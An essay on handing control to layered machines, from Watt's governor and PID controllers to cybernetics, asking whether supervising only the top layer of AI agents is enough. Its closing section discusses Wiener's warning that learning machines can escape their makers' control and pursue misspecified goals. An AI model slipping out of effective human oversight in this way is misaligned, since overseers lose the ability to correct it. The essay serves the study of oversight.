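# Delegating control to layers of machines, and whether supervising the top level is enough

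## The argument that supervising the top level is enough

People have mostly handed control of technical processes to machines in stages. One machine took over moving a valve or a damper, another took over directing that machine, and the people who had done these jobs went on to set goals and watch results. This happened with steam engines from the 1780s, and later with chemical plants, computer programming, airliners, share trading and data centres. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, now direct other AI agents.

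Each machine or program in such a chain is a layer. It takes commands from the layer above and carries them out through the layer below. The supervisor is the person who sets goals for the topmost machine, monitors its reports and may step in. Top-level supervision means that people see and command only the topmost machine. Some engineers and executives suggest that this will be enough for AI because it was enough for earlier machines. Their claim is partly about history, so one can check it. It is also ambiguous, as an ordinary heating system shows.

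### From a stove to a building

Someone who heats a room with a stove looks at a thermometer, compares the reading with the temperature they want, and adds wood or closes the damper. This is a feedback loop, which measures a result, compares it with a target, called the setpoint, and acts on the difference. Here the person does all three jobs.

Feeding the stove by the clock, one log an hour whatever the weather, involves no feedback, and a little physics shows how badly it works. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and ventilation control, give a simple model of a heated room. Leaving out sunshine and the warmth of the occupants, it is

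$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_o - T}{R} + Q$$

where $T$ is the room temperature, $T_o$ the temperature outdoors, $Q$ the heat from the stove, $R$ the resistance of the walls to heat flow and $C$ the heat that the room stores per degree. Once the temperature settles, the left side is zero and $T = T_o + RQ$. With a constant fire, then, a night ten degrees colder outside makes the room ten degrees colder inside. A feedback loop changes $Q$ to hold $T$ near the setpoint, and whoever relies on it needs no figure for $R$ or $C$ and no weather forecast. They need a true reading of $T$ and a big enough stove. This is much of why handing a job to a feedback loop is so attractive: the person above can stay ignorant of a great deal and still get the right result.

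In the late 1870s, the janitor was part of the heating system's feedback loop at the State Normal School in Whitewater, Wisconsin. About once an hour he came into the classrooms to read the thermometers, then went back to the basement to adjust the furnace dampers. Warren Johnson, a professor there, wanted to end the interruptions. According to WSJ Society's *W. S. Johnson First Patented Invention*, he put an electric thermostat in each room, connected it to an indicator and a bell in the basement, and received a patent for the thermostat in July 1883. The thermostat did the measuring and comparing, but the janitor still moved the damper when the bell rang. In 1895 Johnson patented a pneumatic system that took over the janitor's remaining work, room by room. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers honours it as the first automated temperature control system in *#244 Multi-Zone Automatic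 Temperature Control System*.

A modern building has a further layer on top. *Smart buildings as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) describes the common design, which has sensors, valves and dampers at the bottom, controllers that hold setpoints in the middle, and a management computer at the top, where people enter the setpoints and the schedules that change them. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues use a four-storey college building in Burnaby, Canada, as their running example. Ten large air-handling units mix, filter, heat and cool the air for its zones. One of them supplies six classrooms and an office area on the fourth floor through seven smaller terminal units.

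In a typical schedule from the same review, the heating setpoint is 69.8°F (21°C) from seven in the morning until ten at night and 60°F (about 16°C) otherwise. Somebody enters those numbers once, and every night at ten the management computer lowers the setpoint and the controllers close the heating valves. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person directs a computer that itself runs the feedback loop that controls the process.

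A layer is opaque if the people *responsible for it* cannot follow or check its inner workings. The controller is not opaque, because the controls technician can do both, even though the manager who entered the numbers probably could not explain how it works out a valve position. The designer has to state what each feedback loop controls, through which device, where its setpoint comes from and by what rule it acts. A specification is an exact statement of what a layer must do, against which people can test the layer or prove it correct. A layer with a good specification can go unwatched for years without being opaque.

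### The argument in premises

The argument for top-level supervision takes three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have passed control of technical processes to machines one layer at a time.
2. At each step people moved up, to setting goals and watching results, and they stayed in control.
3. AI is one more such layer.
4. So people need only supervise the top.

The blogger es617 summarized most of this argument in February 2026, writing that with compilers (programs that translate programmers' code into machine instructions), automatic memory management and cloud infrastructure, "the control plane moved up a layer". es617 also wrote, "We didn't lose control — we moved where control lives." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared agents to the compilers of his youth in a talk covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Agents are Now Part of the Developer Workflow,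 Satya Nadella Says* (2025). In *The Factory Model*, Osmani describes the history of software as one long rise in abstraction.

es617 qualifies this conclusion, though. The same post points out that a compiler gives the same output for the same input and has a formal specification, whereas an AI model may give different outputs and has only loose constraints on its behaviour. es617 accepts that control moved up and expects it to move again, but wants tests, proofs, logs and restricted execution environments in place before people give up reading the code.

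That condition shows where premise 3 is weak. "One more such layer" helps only if AI shares whatever made it safe to stop watching the earlier layers, and premise 3 doesn't specify what that was. *Retire the Abstractions* (2026), by the Stanford research group Hazy Research, suggests one possibility. The researchers deleted a software framework from their own work but kept the reference programs and numerical tolerances they used to judge results. Their rule is "We can only retire a layer once we have an oracle that outlives it", where an oracle is an independent means of telling right output from wrong. If nobody knows what the oracle is, they would keep the layer. They also call themselves a single, biased sample, working in a field they knew deeply, so this is a plausible rule more than a finding.

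Edward Lee, an engineer who has worked with software for 40 years, disputes premise 2. In TU Wien's *Are We Losing Control?*, he argues that people cannot lose control of technology because they never had it. He borrows a French philosopher's remark that builders of Breton fishing boats copy the ones that come back, so in a sense the sea designs them. Software engineers likewise introduce variations, and their tools, their users and the surrounding culture determine which ones survive. I think his argument is mostly about a different kind of control from the one in premise 2.

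Lee asks whether humanity steers technology as a whole, while the argument in premises is about whether particular people can keep a particular process within limits. The Whitewater janitor could do that, regardless of who or what was shaping the heating industry. One of Lee's remarks applies to both questions: machines increasingly select the information people see, and a person who learns about events from the machine is badly placed to correct it.

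Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, the conclusion follows only if people stayed in control because they supervised the top level. If they stayed in control because somebody else kept inspecting the lower layers, the same history is a reason to keep inspecting them.

### Three claims in one conclusion

The claim that people need only supervise the top layer can mean at least three things. One is that the system's day-to-day operator needs to watch only that layer. A much stronger version is that nobody, including technicians, inspectors and manufacturers, needs to watch anything lower. A third is that watching the top layer is enough while everything works, but not when something fails.

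People easily slip from the operator claim to the nobody claim, largely because of the word "we". Ethan, in *The Next Abstraction*, a personal blog post, describes every leap in computing as one in which "we stop caring about the layer below", and looks ahead to teams that ship software without reading any of its code. But when working programmers left what lay below the compiler to the toolmakers, an earlier change that Dash (2026) describes, the toolmakers went on caring about it.

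The building shows the difference more plainly. Suppose a steam boiler in the basement heats it and the building manager watches a screen upstairs. The operator claim is true of this manager, who may never see the boiler. In *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* (2011), Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported a significant increase in unmanned boilers, which it attributed mainly to more reliable electronic controls.

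The nobody claim is false of the same boiler. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Steam Boilers* (2024), written for British industrial and commercial sites, has five levels of supervision:

| Level | Trained boiler operator | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Local control and alarms | Beside the boiler whenever it runs | Controls may be very basic |
| Fail safe and alarm | On site, within five minutes of the boiler house | Boiler shuts itself down safely after any malfunction |
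| Automatic shutdown on limiters | Visits at least daily | Another trained person on site answers alarms |
| Remotely monitored fail safe | Visits at least daily | Remote staff see the main data and all alarms; a lost connection sounds an alarm |
| Remotely continuously monitored | Visits at least every 72 hours | Automatic water checks at least every 24 hours; a lost connection shuts the boiler down |

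The person who answers alarms needs to know very little. The association's sample instruction begins "If this red light comes on press this red button". But every level still requires visits from the operator, and the association describes the 72-hour level as extremely rare. British law also requires a competent person to examine the boiler periodically under a written scheme.

The supervision levels themselves are guidance, and they exclude boilers under 70 kW, which includes most home boilers. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Guidance on the Safe Operation of Hot Water Boilers* (2020) is a parallel document for hot-water boilers and also covers how much supervision and maintenance a site needs.

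The visits are justified because boiler explosions have killed people. The Combustion Engineering Association's *Safe management of industrial steam and hot water boilers* attributes these explosions to bad design, siting, installation, operation and maintenance. A room thermometer gives little warning of these problems. For example, scale can build up inside a boiler until the metal overheats, while every classroom upstairs stays at its set temperature.

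*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar division of labour in its framework for overseeing AI. A radiologist corrects the AI-written report on one patient, a system designer looks for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Someone who observes only the radiologist could easily conclude that oversight consists only of checking single reports. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real power to do so.

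That leaves the compromise claim that supervising the top level is enough during normal running, which the boiler guidance supports only in part. At every level of automation, the association wants a competent operator present when the boiler starts from cold and when anyone resets it after a lockout, and it doesn't allow people who only monitor alarms to reset it. But the daily and 72-hour visits take place during normal running and help keep the boiler running normally.

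The compromise also assumes that the supervisor can tell when normal operation has ended. *Decentralized Thermal Control of Buildings* (2021) simulates a faulty sensor that reads 0°C, which makes the controller heat the room at full capacity. The feedback loop is working as designed, but on a false measurement. A manager might well notice a classroom reading 0°C on her screen. Other faults don't show up in room temperatures. If a bad sensor makes an air handler send out air that is too cold, the terminal units can reheat it, so the rooms stay on target while the building wastes energy.

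Faults are common. Crowe, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings*, analysed reports from fault-detection software on 3,660 air handlers and 53,865 terminal units. On an average day, 40% of the air handlers and 30% of the terminal units had at least one reported fault. Some of these reports will be false alarms, and many of the faults are surely minor. The buildings are also not a representative sample, since owners who pay for such software may well run better buildings than most. But if anything like 40% is right, "normal running" in a large building routinely includes broken parts, and finding them takes separate checks on the lower layers.

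### What to ask of each period

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions under which a person's oversight reduces risk. The person needs causal power, meaning they can take an action that changes the outcome; a broken stop button gives them none. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and choose the action. They need self-control, including the ability to stay attentive during a job that may be very dull. And they need fitting intentions, meaning they want to prevent the harm. These conditions don't require perfect knowledge, so the building manager can do her job without understanding combustion, provided that her screen shows what she needs and a boiler operator will come.

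These conditions apply to one overseer, but the boiler has several, so we should also ask about the others. For every period from the steam governor onwards, we should ask three questions. Who understood the lower layers, if the supervisor did not? What could the people at the top see of those layers, and would a fault have shown? Could anyone have intervened in time, given how fast the process moved and how far away they were?

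## From governors to nested control loops, 1788 to 1950

The first steam engines pumped water, and a pump can run a little fast or slow without harm. James Watt's rotary engines, on sale from the early 1780s, drove factory machinery, which needs a steadier speed. One engine he and his partner Matthew Boulton built in 1788 turned 43 polishing machines in a button and buckle works. Whenever workers stopped a few such machines, the load on the engine fell and it sped up, so somebody had to close the steam valve a little.

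The centrifugal governor took over that job. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, traces it to flour mills. Millstones drift apart as they speed up, which spoils the flour, so millwrights used whirling weights to sense the speed and press the stones back together. Boulton saw such a device at the Albion Mill in London, and by the end of the decade the firm had fitted one to an engine. It works like this:

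1. The engine turns a spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms.
2. If the load falls, the engine speeds up and the balls swing outwards.
3. The arms move a linkage that narrows the steam valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, which slows until the steam again matches the load.

The speed doesn't quite return to its old value, however. A lighter load needs a narrower valve, a narrower valve needs the balls further out, and the balls stay further out only if the engine runs slightly faster. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, a paper of 1868, gave the size of this error:

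$$\text{speed} = V + \frac{P - R}{F}$$

Here $V$ is the normal speed, $P$ the driving power, $R$ the resistance and $F$ the strength of the correction per unit of excess speed. Maxwell called such a device a moderator. He kept the word governor for a device that keeps adjusting until the speed returns to $V$.

### Hunting and Maxwell's condition

According to that formula, increasing $F$ reduces the error. But engines with stronger or more exact governors often hunted, meaning their speed kept swinging above and below the target. A governor's parts have inertia and take time to move, so by the time the valve has narrowed enough, the engine may already be slowing. The valve then overshoots in the other direction.

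Maxwell came to the problem through an electrical experiment in which a coil had to spin at constant speed. Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor of adjustable strength for such work. As the experimenters increased its strength, the speed recovered more quickly from a disturbance, but beyond some point the governor began to oscillate and the main shaft began to jerk.

Maxwell showed that a small disturbance can do four things: grow steadily, die away steadily, swing more and more widely, or swing less and less. Only a machine whose disturbances die away is any use. Jenkin's governor and its machine together form a third-order system, whose behaviour depends on the roots of a cubic equation:

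$$x^3 + ax^2 + bx + c = 0$$

With $a$, $b$ and $c$ all positive, disturbances die away exactly when $ab > c$. In the borderline case, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so the cubic has a pair of purely imaginary roots, $\pm i\omega$, and factors as $(x + a)(x^2 + \omega^2)$. Multiplying out gives $b = \omega^2$ and $c = a\omega^2$, so $c = ab$, and if $c is any larger, the swings grow.

In Jenkin's governor, more braking power raises $c$ without changing $a$ or $b$, while fluid friction on the moving parts raises $a$ and $b$. Friction, which engineers normally want to remove, therefore keeps the machine steady. Maxwell recommended hanging the governor's weight in a viscous liquid if the oil at the axle didn't provide enough friction. Switching to a thinner oil could make a steady machine start hunting.

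Suppose $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, so that $c$ must stay below 6 for the loop to be stable. In an engine with $c = 5$, each swing after a disturbance is about a fifth smaller than the last. In one with $c = 7$, each swing is about a fifth larger, until the governor reaches the end of its travel. Before anything disturbs them, both engines run at the same steady speed, so an attendant who can see only the speed learns little about whether the loop is stable. If the attendant reacts to the first swings by strengthening the governor, $c$ goes up and the hunting gets worse.

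An attendant could do better by timing how long the swings take to die away, because they last longer as $c$ approaches 6. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) cites growing evidence that such slowing predicts feedback instability across very different systems. It also cautions that the controller's constant influence often makes it hard to pinpoint when instability begins from this sign alone.

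Most people who made governors didn't understand this either. Maxwell remarked that inventors naturally confined their attention to the way a machine was designed to act. He couldn't fully solve the equation for a compound governor because it was of the fifth degree, but he noted that the device "has been constructed and used". Edward Routh found a general condition in work that won a Cambridge prize in 1877, and Adolf Hurwitz later derived it independently in Zurich. Still, Bissell reports that few engineers of the period analysed the dynamics of feedback.

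The history of delegation starts with people relying on a layer whose stability they mostly couldn't calculate. I suspect they avoided trouble largely because anyone standing next to the engine could see the governor's balls oscillating and close the steam valve by hand.

### Steering aircraft and ships

Elmer Sperry and his son Lawrence demonstrated an aircraft stabiliser in Paris in 1914. Four gyroscopes formed a platform that kept its orientation while the aircraft tilted around it. Linked electrical, mechanical and pneumatic parts measured the tilt and moved the control surfaces to correct it in pitch (nose up or down) and roll. The stabiliser also adjusted the strength of its corrections to suit the aircraft's speed. According to Bissell, Elmer Sperry based the design on his intuition about how the system behaved, without a theoretical foundation. By the mid-1930s several airlines were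 using Sperry autopilots, the forerunners of modern ones, on long flights.

Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian engineer who had emigrated to the United States, supplied a theory for ships in 1922. He started from what a good helmsman does and turned it into a rule for the rudder angle $\rho$, given the angle $\alpha$ by which the ship is off course:

$$\rho = m\int \alpha\,dt + n\,\alpha + p\,\frac{d\alpha}{dt}$$

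According to Chemistry World's *Keeping everything under control*, the three terms depend on how long the ship has been off course, how far off it is, and how sharply its course is changing. Engineers call them integral, proportional and derivative action. Without integral action, a steady wind holds the ship permanently off course, just as a changed load holds Watt's engine permanently off speed. Integral action keeps increasing the rudder angle until the error is gone.

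Integral action can also make the ship unstable. Bennett (1984), in *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships*, gives the condition that Minorsky derived, which simplifies to

$$(B + kp)\,n > A\,m$$

where $A$ is the ship's inertia, $B$ its resistance to turning and $k$ the power of the rudder. This is Maxwell's $ab > c$ again. Minorsky could also explain why steering by the error angle alone had worked on small vessels and failed on large ones: as ships get bigger, their inertia grows faster than their resistance to turning.

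He tested automatic steering on the battleship *New Mexico* in 1923, using a simpler rule without the integral term. At first the ship settled into a yaw of about two degrees. After he added a correction for the ship's angular acceleration, the rudder needed to move only two or three degrees. The rudder indicator on the bridge couldn't show movements of less than five degrees, so the officers saw a motionless pointer while the machine kept the ship on course. If a fault had doubled the rudder movement from two degrees to four, the pointer would still not have moved.

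The trials succeeded, but the navy removed the equipment because, in one captain's words, its crews were "very definitely and strenuously opposed to automatic steering". Sperry's ship autopilot was the commercial success. A Sperry company director called its method of checking the ship's swing "an unscientific dodge" and said it had defied his mathematics. In 1937 Minorsky worked out that the method added a response to acceleration. By then the autopilot had been on the market for years, so its buyers had relied on trials and experience at sea rather than a proof.

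### The operator chooses the setpoint

In process plants, controllers ran on compressed air. A change in temperature, for example, moved a small flap towards or away from a leaking nozzle. This changed the air pressure behind the nozzle, and that pressure drove a valve. The early versions were far too sensitive. In Foxboro's, a change of 1% of the instrument's scale moved the air pressure across its full range.

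Clesson Mason of Foxboro brought this under control by feeding the controller's output pressure back to the flap. His Stabilog, announced in 1931, combined proportional and integral action. A rival firm, Taylor, followed in 1933. Its redesigned Fulscope of 1939 had all three of Minorsky's terms, each adjustable at the plant. Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID Controller*, estimates that American makers sold more than 75,000 automatic controllers between 1925 and 1935, most of them simple on-off devices.

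The operator's job was to choose the setpoint, which on an early Foxboro controller meant turning a cam. But controllers took over the rest of the work gradually. In the 1920s many makers still recommended sending part of the steam through a bypass with a hand-set valve, which operators had to adjust whenever the load or setpoint changed a lot.

Other people looked after the controllers themselves. The makers' field engineers worked closely with customers, improvised fixes and reported what they learned to head office. The plant had its own instrument department. Peters (1941), in *getting the most from automatic control*, thought the average head of such a department could grasp enough theory for most purposes with little or no mathematics. Theory was scarce at the time. The engineer A. Ivanoff had written in 1933 that automatic temperature regulation was "a vast practical edifice on negligible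 theoretical foundations". Even the makers had no established way of choosing the three settings until J. G. Ziegler and N. B. Nichols of Taylor published one in 1942.

Instrument makers found a way to show some faults from a distance. The Chemical Engineer's *Taking a Look Back at Control* explains that the standard air signal came to range from 3 to 15 pounds per square inch, and anything below 3 meant a failure. If zero pressure had stood for a zero reading, an operator could not have told a burst pipe from a cold vessel.

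### A loop inside a loop

Sperry's ship autopilot already had two loops. The outer one compared the heading with the desired course, and the inner one controlled the motor that worked the steering engine. Plant engineers call this cascade control. GlobalSpec's *Basic and Advanced Regulatory Control* defines it as one feedback controller adjusting the setpoint of another, and gives the typical example of a temperature controller setting the target for a flow controller.

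Suppose the flow is steam for heating a tank. If the steam pressure drops, less steam passes through the valve. With a single loop, the controller doesn't respond until the tank has cooled enough for its thermometer to register the change. With an inner loop, the flow controller opens the valve further within seconds and the tank hardly cools. The textbook chapter *cascade control* describes the same effect in a dryer, where disturbances to the incoming air never affect the outer controller's measurement as long as the inner controller keeps that air's temperature steady.

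This works only if the inner loop is faster than the outer one. Suppose the flow responds as slowly as the tank. The outer controller raises the flow target, sees no change in temperature yet, and raises the target further. When the flow catches up, there is too much steam and the temperature overshoots, which is hunting again, this time between two controllers.

Maxwell's condition shows how much the speed matters. Let the flow settle with a time constant $t_1$ and the tank with a time constant $t_2$, and let the outer controller change the flow target at a rate $k$ times the temperature error. With temperature and flow in matching units, the system is third-order, and $ab > c$ becomes

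$$k < \frac{1}{t_1} + \frac{1}{t_2}$$

If the two are equally fast, $k$ must stay below $2/t_2$. If the inner loop is five times faster, the limit is $6/t_2$, so the outer controller can correct errors three times as strongly before the system becomes unstable. At $k = 4/t_2$, for example, the system is stable only with the faster inner loop.

Teaching materials differ slightly on how much faster the inner loop must be. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* calls for an inner loop at least three times as fast as the outer one, though it says twice as fast may be enough in some cases and ten times isn't necessary. NPTEL's *Module 5 : Other control strategies* gives no number but says cascade control has little or no advantage unless the inner process is significantly faster. It also recommends tuning the inner loop first and designing the outer one around it, so the outer loop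 depends on the inner one already being tuned correctly.

### How a good loop hides a fault

A good inner loop has a cost, which a small calculation brings out. Let the setpoint be 1 and the output $y$. The controller multiplies the error by a gain $K$, so its effort is $u = K(1 - y)$. The process turns effort into output with a gain $G$, so $y = Gu$. Solving the two equations gives

$$y = \frac{KG}{1 + KG}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{1 + KG}$$

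Take $K = 50$ and $G = 1$. The output is then $50/51$, or 0.98 of the target, and the effort is also 0.98.

Now let scale build up on a heating coil until it delivers half as much heat for the same valve opening, so that $G = 0.5$. Without feedback, the output would fall by half. With it, the output falls only to $25/26$, or 0.96, while the effort rises from 0.98 to 1.92. Real valves can only open so far, so suppose that the effort can't go above 2:

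| Process gain $G$ | Output | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 2.00 (limit) |
| 0.24 | 0.48 | 2.00 (limit) |

The top two rows show the reason to delegate. When the process lost half its strength, the output barely changed, so the layer above did not need to respond.

The same rows also show the danger of watching only the output. The supervisor sees a drop of two hundredths, which could easily pass for noise, although the coil is close to the point where it can no longer do its job. Once the effort reaches its limit, there is effectively no feedback, and the next halving of $G$ halves the output. The supervisor therefore notices the problem late, when no reserve is left.

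Integral action, an improvement engineers had wanted since the days of Watt's governor, makes this worse by removing even the error of two hundredths. The output stays at exactly 1.00 until the valve is fully open, so the small error that the Stabilog removed had been the only outward sign of trouble. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later said of control rooms that automatic control conceals failures.

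The fault can still be detected, because the effort has nearly doubled. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally makes a fault harder to detect by weakening its effect. In its experiments on a system under feedback control, however, software detectors found all three introduced faults, and each detector responded to only one. In the coil example, charting the valve position beside the temperature would be enough, provided that somebody in the instrument department looked at the chart before the valve was fully open.

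## Theories of control through levels, and the dispute between Wiener and Samuel, 1956 to 1967

An engineer can use Maxwell's condition to check whether a particular loop will settle, but not to determine how much the supervisor of several such loops can leave alone. Between 1956 and 1967, a psychiatrist, a professor of administration and an economist each worked out part of an answer to that second problem, mostly without machines like Watt's in mind.

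### How many responses a supervisor needs

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist Ashby (1956) described regulation as a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, which the regulator tries to make *a*.

| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
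| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table the regulator always wins by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. But without column γ, disturbance 3 leads to *b* or *c* whatever the regulator does.

If no column of a table contains the same outcome twice, a regulator with $c$ responses can produce any given outcome against at most $c$ of the disturbances. Across $r$ disturbances, there must therefore be at least $r/c$ different outcomes. A supervisor with 10 responses who faces 1,000 distinct disturbances, for example, can't get fewer than 100 different outcomes. Better training won't lower this minimum, because the calculation already assumes that the supervisor recognises every disturbance and picks the best response.

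Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of distinct possibilities, and on a logarithmic scale the law becomes

$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R$$

for the varieties of outcomes, disturbances and responses. It is a fact about tables and, as Ashby pointed out, owes nothing to experiment.

This minimum depends heavily on the condition on the columns, however. Under that condition, every disturbance would produce a different outcome if the supervisor always gave the same response. Many real processes don't meet it. Ashby's example is a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to the same negligible effect on the tissue inside. If each outcome can appear up to $k$ times in a column, the minimum drops to $r/(kc)$. With $k = 100$, ten responses could in principle hold 1,000 disturbances to a single outcome.

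Lower layers can absorb disturbances for a supervisor. Some block them passively, like a shell or the insulation in a building. Others counter each one as it comes, like Ashby's fencer, who wears no armour and parries instead. A room controller responds to hundreds of combinations of wind, sun and people to keep the room at 21°C. The building manager can get by with a few responses because the controller supplies the variety of responses that she lacks. If it fails, the disturbances it was absorbing reach her, and she has few ways to respond.

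*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later web page, objects to Ashby's slogan that only variety can destroy variety. A bacterium copes with a complex environment using just two actions, moving about more or moving about less. This example counts against the slogan but not against the version of the law that includes $k$, because many different disturbances have the same outcome for the bacterium.

The law also limits what a regulator can do with the information it gets. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, with two bits to a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, under 6% of the ten million he would need for complete control. However clever he is, he has to leave most of the enemy's moves to his subordinates. The law is therefore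 a good argument for delegating, but it doesn't guarantee that the subordinates will do the job properly.

### When the top can ignore detail

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that for someone to treat a complicated part as a simple unit, the whole must be nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within parts and weak between them. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run.

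His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Each cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the rooms are at the same temperature too. Once the temperature is even within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

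A small version has two rooms of two cubicles each, where every cubicle borders one cubicle in its own room and one in the other. Per degree of difference, heat crosses a partition within a room at a rate $r$ and a wall between rooms at a rate $\varepsilon$. Differences within a room then shrink at a rate of about $2r$, and the difference between the rooms' averages shrinks at $2\varepsilon$. With $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per hour, after three hours a 10-degree difference within a room has fallen to about 0.02 degrees, while a 10-degree difference between the rooms is still 9.4. If the walls were as thin as the partitions, both differences would fade together, and at no point could one thermometer represent a whole room while the rooms still differed.

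So the top level can work without details of the parts only while interactions between the parts are weak, and slow compared with the processes inside them. Cascade control similarly requires the inner loop to be faster than the outer one.

People can destroy this property without noticing. Simon observed that nerve cells and telephone wires "permit very specific strong interactions at great distances", so wiring two distant parts together may turn them into one part. A shared component can do the same, as a single steam main might in a building. Simon had to qualify his account of the economy for this reason. Most prices depend heavily on only a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to nearly every industry.

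He also admitted that complex systems without such a structure may largely escape people's observation and understanding. This should make us a little suspicious of the history of delegation, because people probably first automated the processes that divided neatly into parts, and success with those is weaker evidence about the processes that don't.

### Two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for building in levels is about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

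If each added part carries a 1% chance of an interruption, Simon calculated, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Study questions from MIT credit Nancy Lynch with pointing out that the calculation is wrong, though only by a factor of two. With an interruption chance of $p$, it takes on average

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n} - 1}{p}$$

additions to put $n$ parts together in an unbroken run. For Tempus that is about 2.3 million. Hora needs 10.6 for each of his 111 assemblies, or roughly 1,170 in all, so the ratio is about 2,000. Simon had in effect charged Hora five parts per attempt, which is the cost of an interrupted one, although nine attempts in ten run to the full ten parts.

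Either figure is a strong reason to build in levels. But the parable assumes that a finished subassembly is sound, so Hora never has to look inside it again. If each of the 111 subassemblies had a 1% chance of a hidden defect, only about a third of his watches would be free of defects, since $0.99^{111} \approx 0.33$. He could still build quickly, but he would need to test each subassembly before using it.

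The MIT questions also separate two uses of hierarchy, stability and delegation, and give internet names as an example of delegation. Whoever gives out the name "mit" within "edu" lets someone else give out names within "mit", and so on down to a single computer. Every full name is unique as long as each person avoids repeats in their own list. Nobody at the top needs to know the names at the bottom. Delegation works about as well here as it can, because the parts of the job hardly interact and the requirement on each is exact.

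### What gets lost on the way down

Most instructions leave more room for interpretation. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson published a model of a firm in which each level carries out only a fraction $a$ of the intention of the level above. With $n$ levels there are $n - 1$ handovers, so the share that survives to the bottom is

$$a^{\,n-1}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and six levels, this is $0.9^5$, or 0.59. Every manager sees direct subordinates do 90% of what they should, which may seem acceptable, but the firm loses 41% of what the person at the top intended. Williamson used the model to explain why firms don't grow without limit. If each manager has $s$ subordinates, adding a level multiplies the workforce by $s$ but the useful work only by $as$.

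The result is very sensitive to $a$. At 0.99, six levels keep 95% of the intention, and at 0.999 they keep 99.5%. A machine that follows an exact specification can have an $a$ very close to 1, so the loss is mainly a concern for layers that have to interpret what they receive.

It also leaves out feedback. Suppose the top measures the result at the bottom and pushes harder when it falls short, using the controller with a gain of 50 from the heating-coil example. The chain now acts as a weak process with $G = 0.59$, and the result is

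$$\frac{50 \times 0.59}{1 + 50 \times 0.59} \approx 0.97$$

The loss drops from 41% to about 3%, without any improvement in the levels between.

Demanding more from the top works well if the levels merely do too little. If they put the missing effort into something else, demanding more also increases that misdirected effort. In the example, the top has to demand 1.64 times the original effort, so the misdirected part rises from 0.41 to 0.67.

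The measurement also has to bypass the chain. Suppose reports pass up through the same five steps, and each level overstates its results by a ninth. Together, the five exaggerations multiply the result by 1.69, so a true 0.59 is reported as 1.00. The top level then detects no error and corrects nothing. A thermometer in the classroom avoids this problem because it measures the result where it occurs.

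### Wiener's warning

None of these theories covers a layer that changes its own rules. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had given the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He discussed machines that learn in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

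Wiener's main example was a checkers program that scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stops playing, works out which weights would best have separated its won games from its lost ones, and continues with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, programs could beat the people who wrote them. Wiener concluded that such programs "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

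The checkers program is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, because it could only reweight factors that its programmer had listed, and he could switch it off between moves. But it does establish that someone can write all of a program's rules and still be unable to foresee what it will do.

Wiener's broader argument has two parts. The first is that a machine may act faster than people can judge what it is doing. He granted that people could perhaps understand any machine "sooner or later", but thought this might be long after the machine had finished its task. In his view, people's understanding of machines would have to keep pace with the machines' performance.

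The other part is about goals. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Without any malfunction, it makes bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people can't interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

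The bottle factory example doesn't support the point about speed very well, since six months is plenty of time to count the bottles in a warehouse. The owner set the wrong goal and then, presumably, judged the factory by it, so the production figures would have looked excellent throughout. Wiener did see that the power to stop a machine is not enough without information. He compared the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't feel the position of his limbs and so can't stand up. Sterz and colleagues make the same distinction with their conditions of causal power and epistemic access.

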